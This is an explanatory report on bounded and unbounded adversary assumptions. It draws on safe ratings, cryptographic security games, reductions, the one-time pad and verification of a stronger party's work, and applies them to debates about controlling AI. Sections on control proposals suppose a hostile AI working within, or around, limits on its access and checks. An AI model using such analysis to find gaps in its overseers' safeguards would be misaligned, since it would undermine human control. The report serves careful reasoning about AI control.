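# Bounded and unbounded adversary assumptions in arguments about controlling AI

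## What an adversary assumption says

A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent harm, such as a lock, a cipher, or a rule that two officers must turn their keys together. Some harms are accidental, and the designer has to think about weather, wear and bad luck. Others come from someone who wants the safeguard to fail and will look for its weakest point. Security researchers call this the *adversary*, which may be a person, an organisation or, in recent debates about artificial intelligence, an AI system.

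Whether a safeguard works depends on what the adversary can do, and cryptographers state this as part of a security claim. In the general form given in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (Katz and Lindell, 2007), a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". A common argument about advanced AI is that an AI far more intelligent than its makers will find a way round any safeguard they build. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligent AI, put the point more mildly, calling it "a dicey affair" to try to counter or contain such systems. Both versions of the argument usually leave out what the AI can and cannot do.

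An *adversary model*, also called a threat model, is a written statement of what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can access, what resources it has, and what counts as success for it. An adversary is *bounded* if the model limits the adversary's resources, knowledge, access or number of attempts.

### The parts of an adversary model

Writers divide the model in different ways. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. "Capabilities" covers a lot, so it helps to consider access, resources and number of attempts separately. Burglary-resistant safes are a good example because the safe trade has put figures on nearly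 all of this. The computer scientist Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, considered the trade's attack models far more sophisticated than those of his own field.

An adversary assumption includes the adversary's goal. A thief who wants jewels doesn't mind if the owner finds a ruined door in the morning, but a spy who wants to read secret papers needs the entry to go undetected. The US government therefore sets separate resistance times for different kinds of entry. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists them. A Class 5 container must resist forced entry for 10 minutes, covert entry (which leaves traces that nobody would notice in normal use) for 30 minutes, and surreptitious entry (which leaves no trace) for 20 hours. A Class 6 container has the same covert and surreptitious requirements but no forced-entry requirement, so it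 is suitable for a secret map but a poor choice for gold.

The burglar's knowledge matters most for the lock. Many combination locks reveal small irregularities through the dial, and a practised person can use them to work out the combination. Locks are graded on different assumptions about whether the burglar has learned this technique, which locksmiths call manipulation. Blaze explains that a "Group 1" lock should resist an expert manipulator for at least twenty hours, while the "Group 2" locks on most commercial safes are secure only against people who have never learned the technique.

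Access is what the adversary can reach. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) has classes for which testers attack only the door and front face. The retailer Safe and Vault Store lists a different rating, TL-30 x 6, for safes that have passed a 30-minute test on all six sides. An ordinary TL-30 rating doesn't cover an attacker who can get behind the safe, so the owner relies on the wall to prevent that.

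An adversary's resources are time, tools and people. For gun safes, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a first level at which one technician attacks for five minutes with common hand tools, and a second at which two technicians attack for ten minutes with carbide drills and pressure devices. The time limit also needs a definition, because the TL-30 test counts only the time a tool is on the safe, so a safe rated for 30 minutes may take much longer to open in a real burglary.

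It is easy to forget to state how many attempts the adversary gets. A three-number dial with 100 marks suggests 100³, or a million, combinations, but the mechanism tolerates small dialling errors and restricts the last number, and Blaze puts the real figure as low as 51,200. That is still too many for a burglar to try by hand, but a robotic dialler can get through them overnight or over a weekend. Manipulation can also continue across several interrupted visits, so limiting the length of each visit gives little protection unless the number of visits is limited too.

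Finally, an adversary assumption defines what counts as success. At UL Solutions' second level, technicians try to make a six-square-inch opening in the safe; at the third, the safe must keep any opening to two square inches. Without a figure like this, the maker and the tester could disagree about whether a drill hole counts as a break-in.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

"Unbounded adversary" can mean any of three things, and an argument that is sound for one meaning can fail for another.

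The oldest technical meaning of "unbounded" is *unlimited computing power*. The chapter *Perfectly Secret Encryption* in Katz and Lindell's textbook covers ciphers that stay secure even against an adversary with "unbounded computational power". This adversary can try every possible key instantly, but its access is limited to what passes along the line, so it cannot read the key off the sender's desk. This report calls it the *computationally unbounded adversary*.

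An assumption can also leave the adversary's ability *unspecified*. "Smarter than any human" sets a minimum for that ability but no maximum, which is different from assuming that the ability is infinite. Yudkowsky (2015) gives an example in *Cognitive uncontainability*. A novice who plays a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board. He can still be sure that it will not reach out and upset the board, because he knows that the legal moves of chess are the only actions it can take.

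The chess program does not have an *unlimited range of possible actions*. The short entry *Rich domain* places settings on a spectrum from tic-tac-toe, as a pure game of logic, through chess and go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world. A *rich domain* is a setting with too many possible strategies to search and no known rule that excludes the dangerous ones. Carlini and colleagues show that every defence of an image classifier fails trivially when its designer assumes no limits on the attacker's actions. An unconstrained attacker does not need clever images, because it can flip bits in the stored network or corrupt the data on the way in.

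Designers can also assume an adversary that can do anything in one part of a system and nothing elsewhere. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025), a paper on blockchain software, describes this assumption in the formal verification of security protocols. There, the adversary is all-powerful on the network but has no power outside it. It intercepts every message and can send any machine whatever it can compute.

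An adversary's computing power, ability to choose well, and available actions can vary independently. A cipher that withstands unlimited computing power does not protect against someone who bribes the clerk, and freedom to act in the real world is of little use to an adversary that chooses badly. The AI argument tends to assume an *open-ended adversary*, whose ability and actions are unspecified except that they exceed the defender's. This differs from the cryptographer's computationally unbounded adversary, and results about the latter do not carry over without further argument.

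### The order of the quantifiers

Much of the disagreement turns on the order of two small words, "every" and "some". Write W(d, a) for "defence d withstands adversary a", and let A be the class of adversaries who keep within some stated limits. A security claim about a particular defence D then has this form:

∀a ∈ A: W(D, a)

In words: D withstands every adversary in A. The pessimist about AI safeguards asserts this instead:

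∀d ∃a: ¬W(d, a)

The pessimist's claim is that for every defence there is some adversary that beats it. This is compatible with the security claim that D withstands every adversary in A, because the adversary that beats D can be outside A. Both claims are true of safes. Even the best safes are not impenetrable, as Blaze remarks, and they differ in how long they take to open, what resources this requires and what evidence it leaves behind. Somebody with enough time and heavy enough tools can open any TL-30 safe, but that does not invalidate the rating. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, makes the pessimist's claim about software, writing that "for every net, there will always be a fish that slips through", but adds that the net is still useful.

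To refute the security claim, the pessimist has to find the adversary inside the class:

∃a ∈ A: ¬W(D, a)

Refuting such a claim requires showing that an adversary who stays within the limits of A can still win. General remarks about cleverer opponents outside those limits are not enough. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to attacks in their field. If researchers claim that a classifier resists changes to an image up to a certain size, by a certain measure, then fooling it with another kind of change is a useful discovery but does not break the defence.

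An adversary outside A need not be stronger than those inside it. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Electronic Safes* (2025) describes two ways to open safes with Securam Prologic electronic locks. One exploits a feature that the maker intended for locksmiths. Omo, one of the two people who found this technique, said he could pull up the code on the spot "with no specialized hardware". He needs less equipment than the technicians with their carbide drills, and a rating in minutes of tool time does not apply to his attack. Neither formula shows whether A contains the adversaries that a safeguard will meet in practice, which is a question of fact.

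The security claim must also hold for every adversary in the class, whatever strategy it uses. Katz and Lindell let a designer make assumptions about the adversary's powers but not about how it will use them, because nobody can foresee every strategy. Testing a safe provides evidence for such a claim but cannot establish it, because testers try the best techniques they know and someone may later find a better one. Blaze therefore accepts the ratings as approximate lower bounds only on the assumption that tools and techniques stop improving.

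There is one more formula, and the AI argument often needs it:

∃a ∀d: ¬W(d, a)

The claim that a single adversary beats every defence does not follow from the pessimist's first claim, that for each defence there is some adversary that beats it. Every lock has a key that opens it, but that doesn't mean one key opens them all. The worry about AI is closer to the single-adversary claim, because it concerns particular systems that people will build, each with whatever abilities it turns out to have. It is very easy to mistake the first claim for the second when the adversary's abilities are left open. A debater can then answer each new defence by adding a new ability, and use the one word "superintelligence" for a whole series of different opponents. A sufficiently intelligent system might have all those abilities at once, but that is a substantial claim about intelligence and needs its own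 argument.

### The AI system as a possible adversary

A *control proposal* is a plan for preventing serious harm from an AI system even if the system's aims are bad. It might restrict the tools the system can use, or require people to check the system's work before it takes effect. Someone who makes such a proposal considers what would happen if the AI were hostile and tries to keep the outcome tolerable. They are not asserting that it is hostile, just as a shopkeeper who buys a safe is not accusing the staff of theft.

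Carlini and colleagues argue that imagining an adversary is useful even where nobody expects one, because it is a way to search for the worst case. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A powerful adversary deliberately looking for the failure has a much better chance, and if even that adversary cannot cause it, there is strong evidence that no unforeseen accident will.

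The comparison with safes is imperfect because a safe's owner would be happy to give a burglar no access at all, while an AI system needs some access to do any work. A control proposal therefore has to hold while the possible adversary has access and is working. This makes it more important to specify the rest of the adversary model. An author who writes "even if its aims are bad" has specified the AI's goal, but still has to address its knowledge, access, resources, attempts and success.

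### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptography offers a classic precedent for assuming that an adversary knows a great deal. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography with six principles for a good cipher system. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this principle as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*: security must lie only in the choice of keys, and the designer should consider everything else public knowledge.

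Katz and Lindell's reasons for the principle are practical. A short key is easier to keep secret than a program thousands of times its length, which an insider may leak or an outsider may reconstruct. If the key gets out, its owners can change it far more easily than the program. And a company can issue everybody the same program with different keys. A designer can assume that the enemy knows the design without believing it, because a safeguard that works under that assumption doesn't depend on keeping the design secret, which is hard to do.

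Kerckhoffs's adversary knows the whole method but is still bounded, because it does not know the key. Carlini and colleagues say that anything a defender proposes to withhold in this way must be easy to replace, and that an adversary who can query the system must not be able to extract it.

Safe-makers have followed the principle only in part. According to Safe and Vault Store, TL-30 testers get the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart before they begin. The trade as a whole prefers obscurity, and Blaze cites a suggestion in a locksmiths' manual that readers destroy the book after learning its techniques. Omo and his colleague Rowley told Securam about their methods in the spring of 2024, then kept quiet until 2025 because of legal threats. For more than a year, owners of the affected safes were unknowingly relying on nobody else finding the same methods.

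Assuming that an adversary knows a design does not require publishing it. Katz and Lindell report that cryptographers today generally want designs published as well, because outsiders who study them will find flaws that the designers missed. People who propose ways to control an AI system can plan as if it knew every detail of the safeguards without giving it the description.

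## How cryptography limits its adversary

Cryptographers define security by describing a game and requiring that no adversary within stated limits can win it much more often than by guessing. The approach goes back to Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), which dealt with a weakness in public-key encryption, where anyone can use the encryption key but only the receiver holds the decryption key. Suppose such a system always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper knows that the reply to an offer is either "accept" or "reject". She can learn the reply without the secret key by encrypting both words and checking which result matches the ciphertext she intercepted.

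Goldwasser and Micali used random numbers in the encryption, so that each message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts. They also set a higher standard for secrecy, under which an adversary with "polynomially bounded computational resources" should find it hard, on average, to extract even a single bit of information about the message.

### The game, step by step

In his lecture slides, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare gives a version of the game for ciphers in which sender and receiver share one secret key. With a coin toss added for simplicity, it goes like this:

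1. A referee, whom cryptographers call the challenger, picks a key at random and tosses a coin to choose "left" or "right". The adversary sees neither the key nor the coin.
2. The adversary submits two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts the left one or the right one, depending on the coin, and returns the ciphertext.
3. The adversary may submit more pairs, up to q in all, and may study the earlier answers before choosing the next pair.
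4. The adversary guesses which way the coin fell.

Its *advantage* is a difference between two probabilities:

Adv(A) = Pr[A answers "right" when the coin fell right] − Pr[A answers "right" when the coin fell left]

An adversary that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one that is correct 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and one that is always correct has an advantage of 1.

The rules let the adversary choose the messages, which real eavesdroppers rarely get to do, so the designer doesn't have to predict what people will send. The two messages must be the same length because a ciphertext usually reveals the length of its message. A scheme can therefore pass this test without hiding length.

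An adversary can win the game in two queries if the cipher always encrypts the same message in the same way. It first submits "accept" as both the left and right messages and keeps the ciphertext. It then submits "accept" on the left and "reject" on the right. If the same ciphertext comes back, the coin fell left, and otherwise it fell right. This gives the adversary an advantage of 1 with almost no computing.

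The game fixes most of the adversary model. The adversary wants to tell two messages apart, knows everything about the scheme except the key, and can request up to q encryptions but no decryptions. In a harder version, the adversary can also ask the challenger to decrypt any ciphertexts except the ones the adversary is trying to identify.

Other definitions of secrecy are possible. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) compared three that looked very different, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and found them essentially equivalent. This agreement is some evidence that the game captures what people want from secrecy.

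### Two ways to limit computing power

The game still needs a limit on how much computation the adversary can use and a threshold above which its advantage counts as a break. Cryptographers set these in two ways.

*Asymptotic security* concerns a family of schemes, one for each value of a security parameter n, which is often the key length. The adversary can be any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Its advantage must be *negligible*, meaning that for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* express this as a limit on guessing, where the adversary may be right with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount.

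Asymptotic definitions of security are convenient for proofs, but they don't specify what key length to use. "Large enough" can mean a different n for each adversary, so these definitions guarantee nothing about a 128-bit key or a key of any other particular length. Their division of attacks into efficient and inefficient also doesn't always match what is practical. An attack that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although nobody could run it even for n = 10, while one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps counts as inefficient, although it finishes after 1,024 steps at n = 10,000.

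*Concrete security*, the approach in Bellare and Rogaway's textbook chapter on symmetric encryption, puts actual numbers on the adversary's resources and advantage. A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if every adversary that runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage of at most ε. For common ways of encrypting long messages with AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, part of ε is roughly the square of the number of 16-byte blocks encrypted under one key, divided by 2¹²⁸. After 64 gibibytes, this part is about 2⁻⁶⁴, which is too small to matter. After 2⁶⁴ blocks, it is about 1, so the guarantee is worthless however little computing the adversary does. Engineers can use this bound to decide when to change the key.

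Concrete security statements leave out how security would change with a larger key, and the step limit t depends on what the analyst counts as a step. They also leave out the effort of inventing an attack, because the definition covers every program that runs within t steps, including programs nobody has written yet. If a fast attack exists, the scheme is already insecure by this definition, even if finding the attack would take another fifty years or a much better mathematician.

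Both definitions therefore limit the adversary's time and access but not its intelligence. Even if an AI thinks of attacks no human would think of, it still belongs to this adversary class unless it exceeds the computing limit t or the query limit q, or takes an action that the game does not include, such as timing the machine that does the encrypting.

### Reductions

Nobody can examine every program that runs within t steps, so cryptographers prove security with a *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem believed to be hard. Bellare (1999) distinguishes the protocols people want to use, such as encryption schemes, from the simpler primitives underneath them. Reductions let analysts concentrate their attacks on a few primitives instead of studying each protocol from scratch.

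Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is a good example because the reduction is short. The public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and a second number y. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r and sends the remainder of r² on division by N. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends the remainder of y·r². The receiver chooses y so that y·r² is never a square modulo N but still passes the quick test that identifies many non-squares. Anyone who knows the primes can tell squares from non-squares. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody else can do so efficiently with much better odds than guessing, an assumption they called the quadratic residuosity assumption.

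Now suppose that someone has a program A that distinguishes encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with an advantage of only 0.02. A second program, B, can use A to decide whether a given number x is a square:

1. B multiplies x by the square of a fresh random number. The result is a square exactly when x is, and looks to A like an ordinary ciphertext.
2. B gives the result to A and records the answer. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, with a new random number each time.
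3. B encrypts many 0s and 1s itself, runs A on those too, and checks which set of answers matches the answers for x.

A small advantage for A becomes near-certainty for B. So if telling squares from non-squares is hard, A cannot exist.

The reduction B runs the attacker A without relying on how A works, so it applies to any successful attacker, including one whose strategy nobody could follow. However, B takes tens of thousands of times as long as A. An asymptotic proof can ignore that factor, but in a concrete proof it means that the reduction rules out only attackers tens of thousands of times faster than the best way of recognising squares. The designer has to compensate with a larger N.

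The result is conditional on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved premise that nobody can solve the underlying problem with feasible effort. The premise is unproved because theorists lack the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds on the effort a problem needs, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone who expects a smarter adversary to defeat a cipher therefore has to argue that the hardness assumption is false, or that the adversary can do something the game leaves out.

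### Searching for a 128-bit key

The most familiar argument for a cipher's strength is based on how long it would take to guess the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 10¹³ years, to try them all. A billion such machines would still need about 10,000 years, though on average they would find the right key in half that time.

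Doubling the speed of an attacker's machines halves the time needed to try every key, and adding one bit to the key restores the original time. AES also supports 256-bit keys, so a designer worried about faster hardware can get an enormous margin for modest extra computation.

The calculation assumes that the adversary has to try the keys one by one, so it doesn't apply if a method can eliminate most keys without trying them. Such methods exist for several kinds of key. In slides for NIST, Regenscheid (2026) rates RSA with a 3,072-bit modulus at only 128 bits of classical strength, because there are much better ways of factoring a number than trying every divisor. The elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA gets the same rating with a 256-bit key, because the best known ordinary attack takes roughly the square root of the number of keys. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, a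 method from 1994, would break both quickly.

So the figure of 10,000 years applies only to the best attack anyone has found. The evidence for AES's security is that many capable people have attacked the cipher for decades without finding a practical shortcut. There is no supporting reduction to a famous mathematical problem.

### Expiry dates

Cryptographers don't expect their assumptions to hold forever, and standards bodies set end dates for them. NIST rates each scheme by its *security strength* in bits. A strength of 112 bits means the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² steps. The billion machines in the example above would get through 2¹¹² keys in about 60 days, so 112 bits no longer looks like a safe margin for secrets that must be kept for a long time.

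The NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a timetable for replacing the public-key schemes that a quantum computer could break. Those with 112 bits of strength, such as RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus, would become "deprecated" after 2030, and the whole group would become "disallowed" after 2035. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, people may still use a deprecated algorithm with restrictions, but a disallowed one is no longer approved. In March 2026 Regenscheid still presented these dates as proposed, and added that shared-key ciphers with at least 128 bits of classical strength would stay approved. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the report as a draft in August. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*, a presidential memorandum had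 already set the 2035 target for federal systems.

A limit on the adversary's computing power has to hold for as long as the secret matters, because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and try to decrypt it later. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some of the encrypted data people collect today could still do damage if somebody decrypts it ten years from now. A cipher that protects a ten-year secret in 2026 must therefore withstand the machines and methods of 2036.

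Discoveries can also bring the dates forward. On 5 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the companies support moving to them faster, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key systems. Both companies had planned to migrate their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days before the disclosure, the US National Security Agency had called for an immediate transition. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon and Apple were among the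 companies that joined the call.

### What AI mathematics has changed

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions about computational hardness that people had expected to stay open for a long time. Some of the answers contradicted assumptions researchers had been using.

One assumption that failed was the *exponential time hypothesis*, which OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved in October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so none could be fundamentally faster than trying every combination. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to n·log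 log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. The method does not extend to all the other problems in the same family, and it gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem.

The result has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's parameters to calculate when the algorithm starts to differ from trying every possibility. The version that achieves the headline bound does so only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The hypothesis was asymptotic, and its failure shows that an asymptotic result may imply little about problems of usable size.

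In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why he believed three such hypotheses, all of which had since turned out to be false. For each, he had noted that many people had tried and failed to find a better algorithm, though he acknowledged that this was "not mathematical evidence". One of the three concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Gasarch had expected that no method could improve on roughly n² steps by any fixed amount in the exponent. Anthropic's method takes about n^1.9992 steps, which for a list of a billion numbers saves under 2%, ignoring constant factors. The improvement is tiny, but it undermines the reasoning behind the conjecture, because the human record of failure had led experts to the wrong answer. That record was not always misleading, since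 OpenAI proved another popular hardness assumption, the unique games conjecture, in the same period.

The best news for defenders came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent*, a quantity defined for an n × n table of numbers, in a number of steps polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

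Encryption needs much more than this. Real attackers work on individual bits and aren't limited to adding and multiplying, and Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the new result does not imply the corresponding one for ordinary circuits. He considers P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine". Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not prove a cipher secure, because it would show only that certain problems have some hard cases, while a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find at the sizes people use. If P = NP, the usual kinds of public-key encryption would have no asymptotic security. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis fell, and the November proofs raised it to 96%.

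AI systems have also attacked ciphers directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of them on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack exploits an unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure and recovers a key for HAWK-256, a version set as a challenge, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took 60 hours to cut HAWK's key strength in half and that each discovery cost about $100,000. Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the time needed to break it by far more than half. If a strength of 128 bits were halved, the single machine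 in the key-search example would need 18 seconds to find the key.

The other attack is 200 to 800 times faster than an existing one on AES-128, but it needs an impractical number of chosen messages and works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds, so full AES-128 is unaffected. An 800-fold speedup against the full cipher would have cut the time the billion machines need from 10,000 years to about 13. The AES result only narrows a safety margin, whereas HAWK's designers relied on a specific assumption about structured lattices that turned out to be wrong.

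The lattice result of 30 November concerns standards already in use. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some problems about which points are close together seem very hard to solve. The security of ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, depends on such problems being hard for *module lattices*, whose extra algebraic structure makes the keys smaller. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

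An internal Claude model found that a quantum computer could solve some of these problems in about n^(log n) steps, where n measures the size of each structured component. For large n, this is far fewer steps than cryptographers had expected. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) points out that ML-KEM reaches its higher security levels by adding components, with n fixed at 256. Against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than known attacks need. The asymptotic assumption about module lattices has therefore failed against quantum adversaries, but ML-KEM's concrete security claim still stands. The group expects the attack to improve and does not know whether it will ever threaten the standard. It found no comparable advance against lattices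 without the extra structure, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for those lattices.

The group accepts that some assumption may fail, so it advises people to choose the highest practical security level, combine schemes that depend on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can replace a scheme quickly. It also asks the AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort each attempt took. Failed attacks are most of the evidence for a hardness assumption, and outsiders can weigh them only if somebody publishes them.

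## What holds against unlimited computing power, and what still gets through

The encryption that protects ordinary internet traffic would fail against a computationally unbounded adversary, because it could try every key. Some other safeguards would survive because they rely on limits to access, meaning there is something the adversary cannot see, predict or change. They don't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so faster machines and better algorithms wouldn't weaken them.

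### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, the key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender and receiver use it only once. Suppose an admiral wants to tell a captain which of eight ports to sail to, and the ports are numbered 000 to 111 in binary. The two already share a secret three-bit key, made by tossing a coin three times. To encrypt the message, the admiral compares it with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Message 101 and key 011 give the ciphertext 110. The captain compares the ciphertext with the key in the same way and gets 101 back.

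An eavesdropper who intercepts 110 can try all eight keys:

| Key tried | Resulting message |
|---|---|
| 000 | 110 |
| 001 | 111 |
| 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 100 | 010 |
| 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 000 |
| 111 | 001 |

Every port appears exactly once, and every key is equally likely, so her search has only given her back the list of ports. If she thought all eight ports equally likely before, she still does. If she gave port 101 a 60% chance, it still has a 60% chance, as Bayes's rule confirms:

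P(message | ciphertext) = P(message) × P(ciphertext | message) / P(ciphertext) = P(message) × (1/8) / (1/8) = P(message)

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon defined *perfect secrecy* as this equality. He was asking how well a cipher could withstand an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower".

He also proved that perfect secrecy always needs this much key. Under any one key, different messages must produce different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not tell them apart. So there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Every message must be able to produce each of these ciphertexts, because otherwise intercepting one would rule some message out. The same message needs a different key to produce each ciphertext, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. There are 2ⁿ possible n-bit messages, so the key must be at least n bits long.

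A huge number of keys is not enough to protect a long message against unlimited computing power. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of ciphertext usually leave only one sensible English reading. His formula also gives a few dozen letters for a 128-bit key. Beyond that length, only the amount of computation needed to find the reading protects the message.

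The one-time pad is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but only if that adversary cannot get the key. In Shannon's scheme, the key travels by some means "supposedly not interceptible", such as a messenger. A spy who copies the key on the way can read the message with pencil and paper. Shannon saw a use for such ciphers at the highest levels of command, or where there are very few possible messages.

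Using the key twice also breaks the guarantee of secrecy. If the admiral later sends 100 with the same key, the ciphertext is 111. The eavesdropper compares it with the earlier ciphertext, 110, and sees that they differ only in the last bit, so the messages must too. That leaves 8 of the 64 possible pairs of ports.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent tampering. An enemy who can alter the signal can change the first bit of 110 and send the captain to port 001 instead of 101, without knowing the key or the message. The eavesdropper still learns that the admiral sent something, so Shannon proposed encrypting and sending a "blank" message whenever there was nothing to report.

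### Checking answers from a much stronger party

The same shift from computing to access occurs when a weak computer checks the work of a strong one. Suppose a party nobody trusts multiplies two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the product is C. Checking by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, as many as doing the work from scratch. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check in the 1970s:

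1. The checker tosses a coin n times to make a list r of 0s and 1s.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two answers. If they differ, C is wrong.

Each multiplication of a table by a list takes only about n² steps. A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, say in column j. One entry of D times r then equals d × rⱼ + s, where s depends on the other coin tosses. However those tosses fell, this entry is nonzero for rⱼ = 1 if s is zero, and for rⱼ = 0 if s is not zero. At least one of the two outcomes of toss j therefore reveals the error, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2.

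For example, take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the supplier claims 51 instead of 50, the check catches it for the lists (0, 1) and (1, 1) and misses it for (0, 0) and (1, 0).

If the checker tosses fresh coins for each round, a wrong answer passes all 40 rounds with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². For tables with 10,000 rows, the 40 rounds take about 12 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. The bound holds however clever the supplier is, because a wrong answer can pass only if the checker's coin tosses happen to miss the error.

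The supplier must commit to C before the checker tosses the coins that determine the list. If the supplier knew the list would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C, because the check would multiply that column by zero. The supplier must also be unable to change its answer between rounds or tamper with the checker's program.

Theorists have extended this idea to *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has little computing power but can toss coins. Suppose the question is how many of the four true-or-false settings of x and y make "x or y" true. If true is 1 and false is 0, the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up its values over the four settings therefore gives the answer, which is 3. A dishonest prover claims the sum is 4.

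The verifier asks for the formula in x alone that comes from adding the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The correct formula is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the liar needs a line whose two values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The verifier then picks a random x from 0 to 100 and does all arithmetic modulo the prime 101. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at that x. At x = 37, for example, it gives 75, but the correct value is 38. To support 75, the liar must then give a false line in y. The verifier picks a random y and checks the line's value there against x + y − xy, which it can compute itself. The liar succeeds with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime can make this probability as small as needed.

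With a hundred variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings to count, but the verifier needs only about a hundred rounds. Adi Shamir built on this method in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can establish in this way to a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the problem of deciding which player can force a win in many board games of limited length. A verifier far too weak to play such a game well can therefore check a claim about who can force a win, provided the prover cannot foresee the verifier's random choices.

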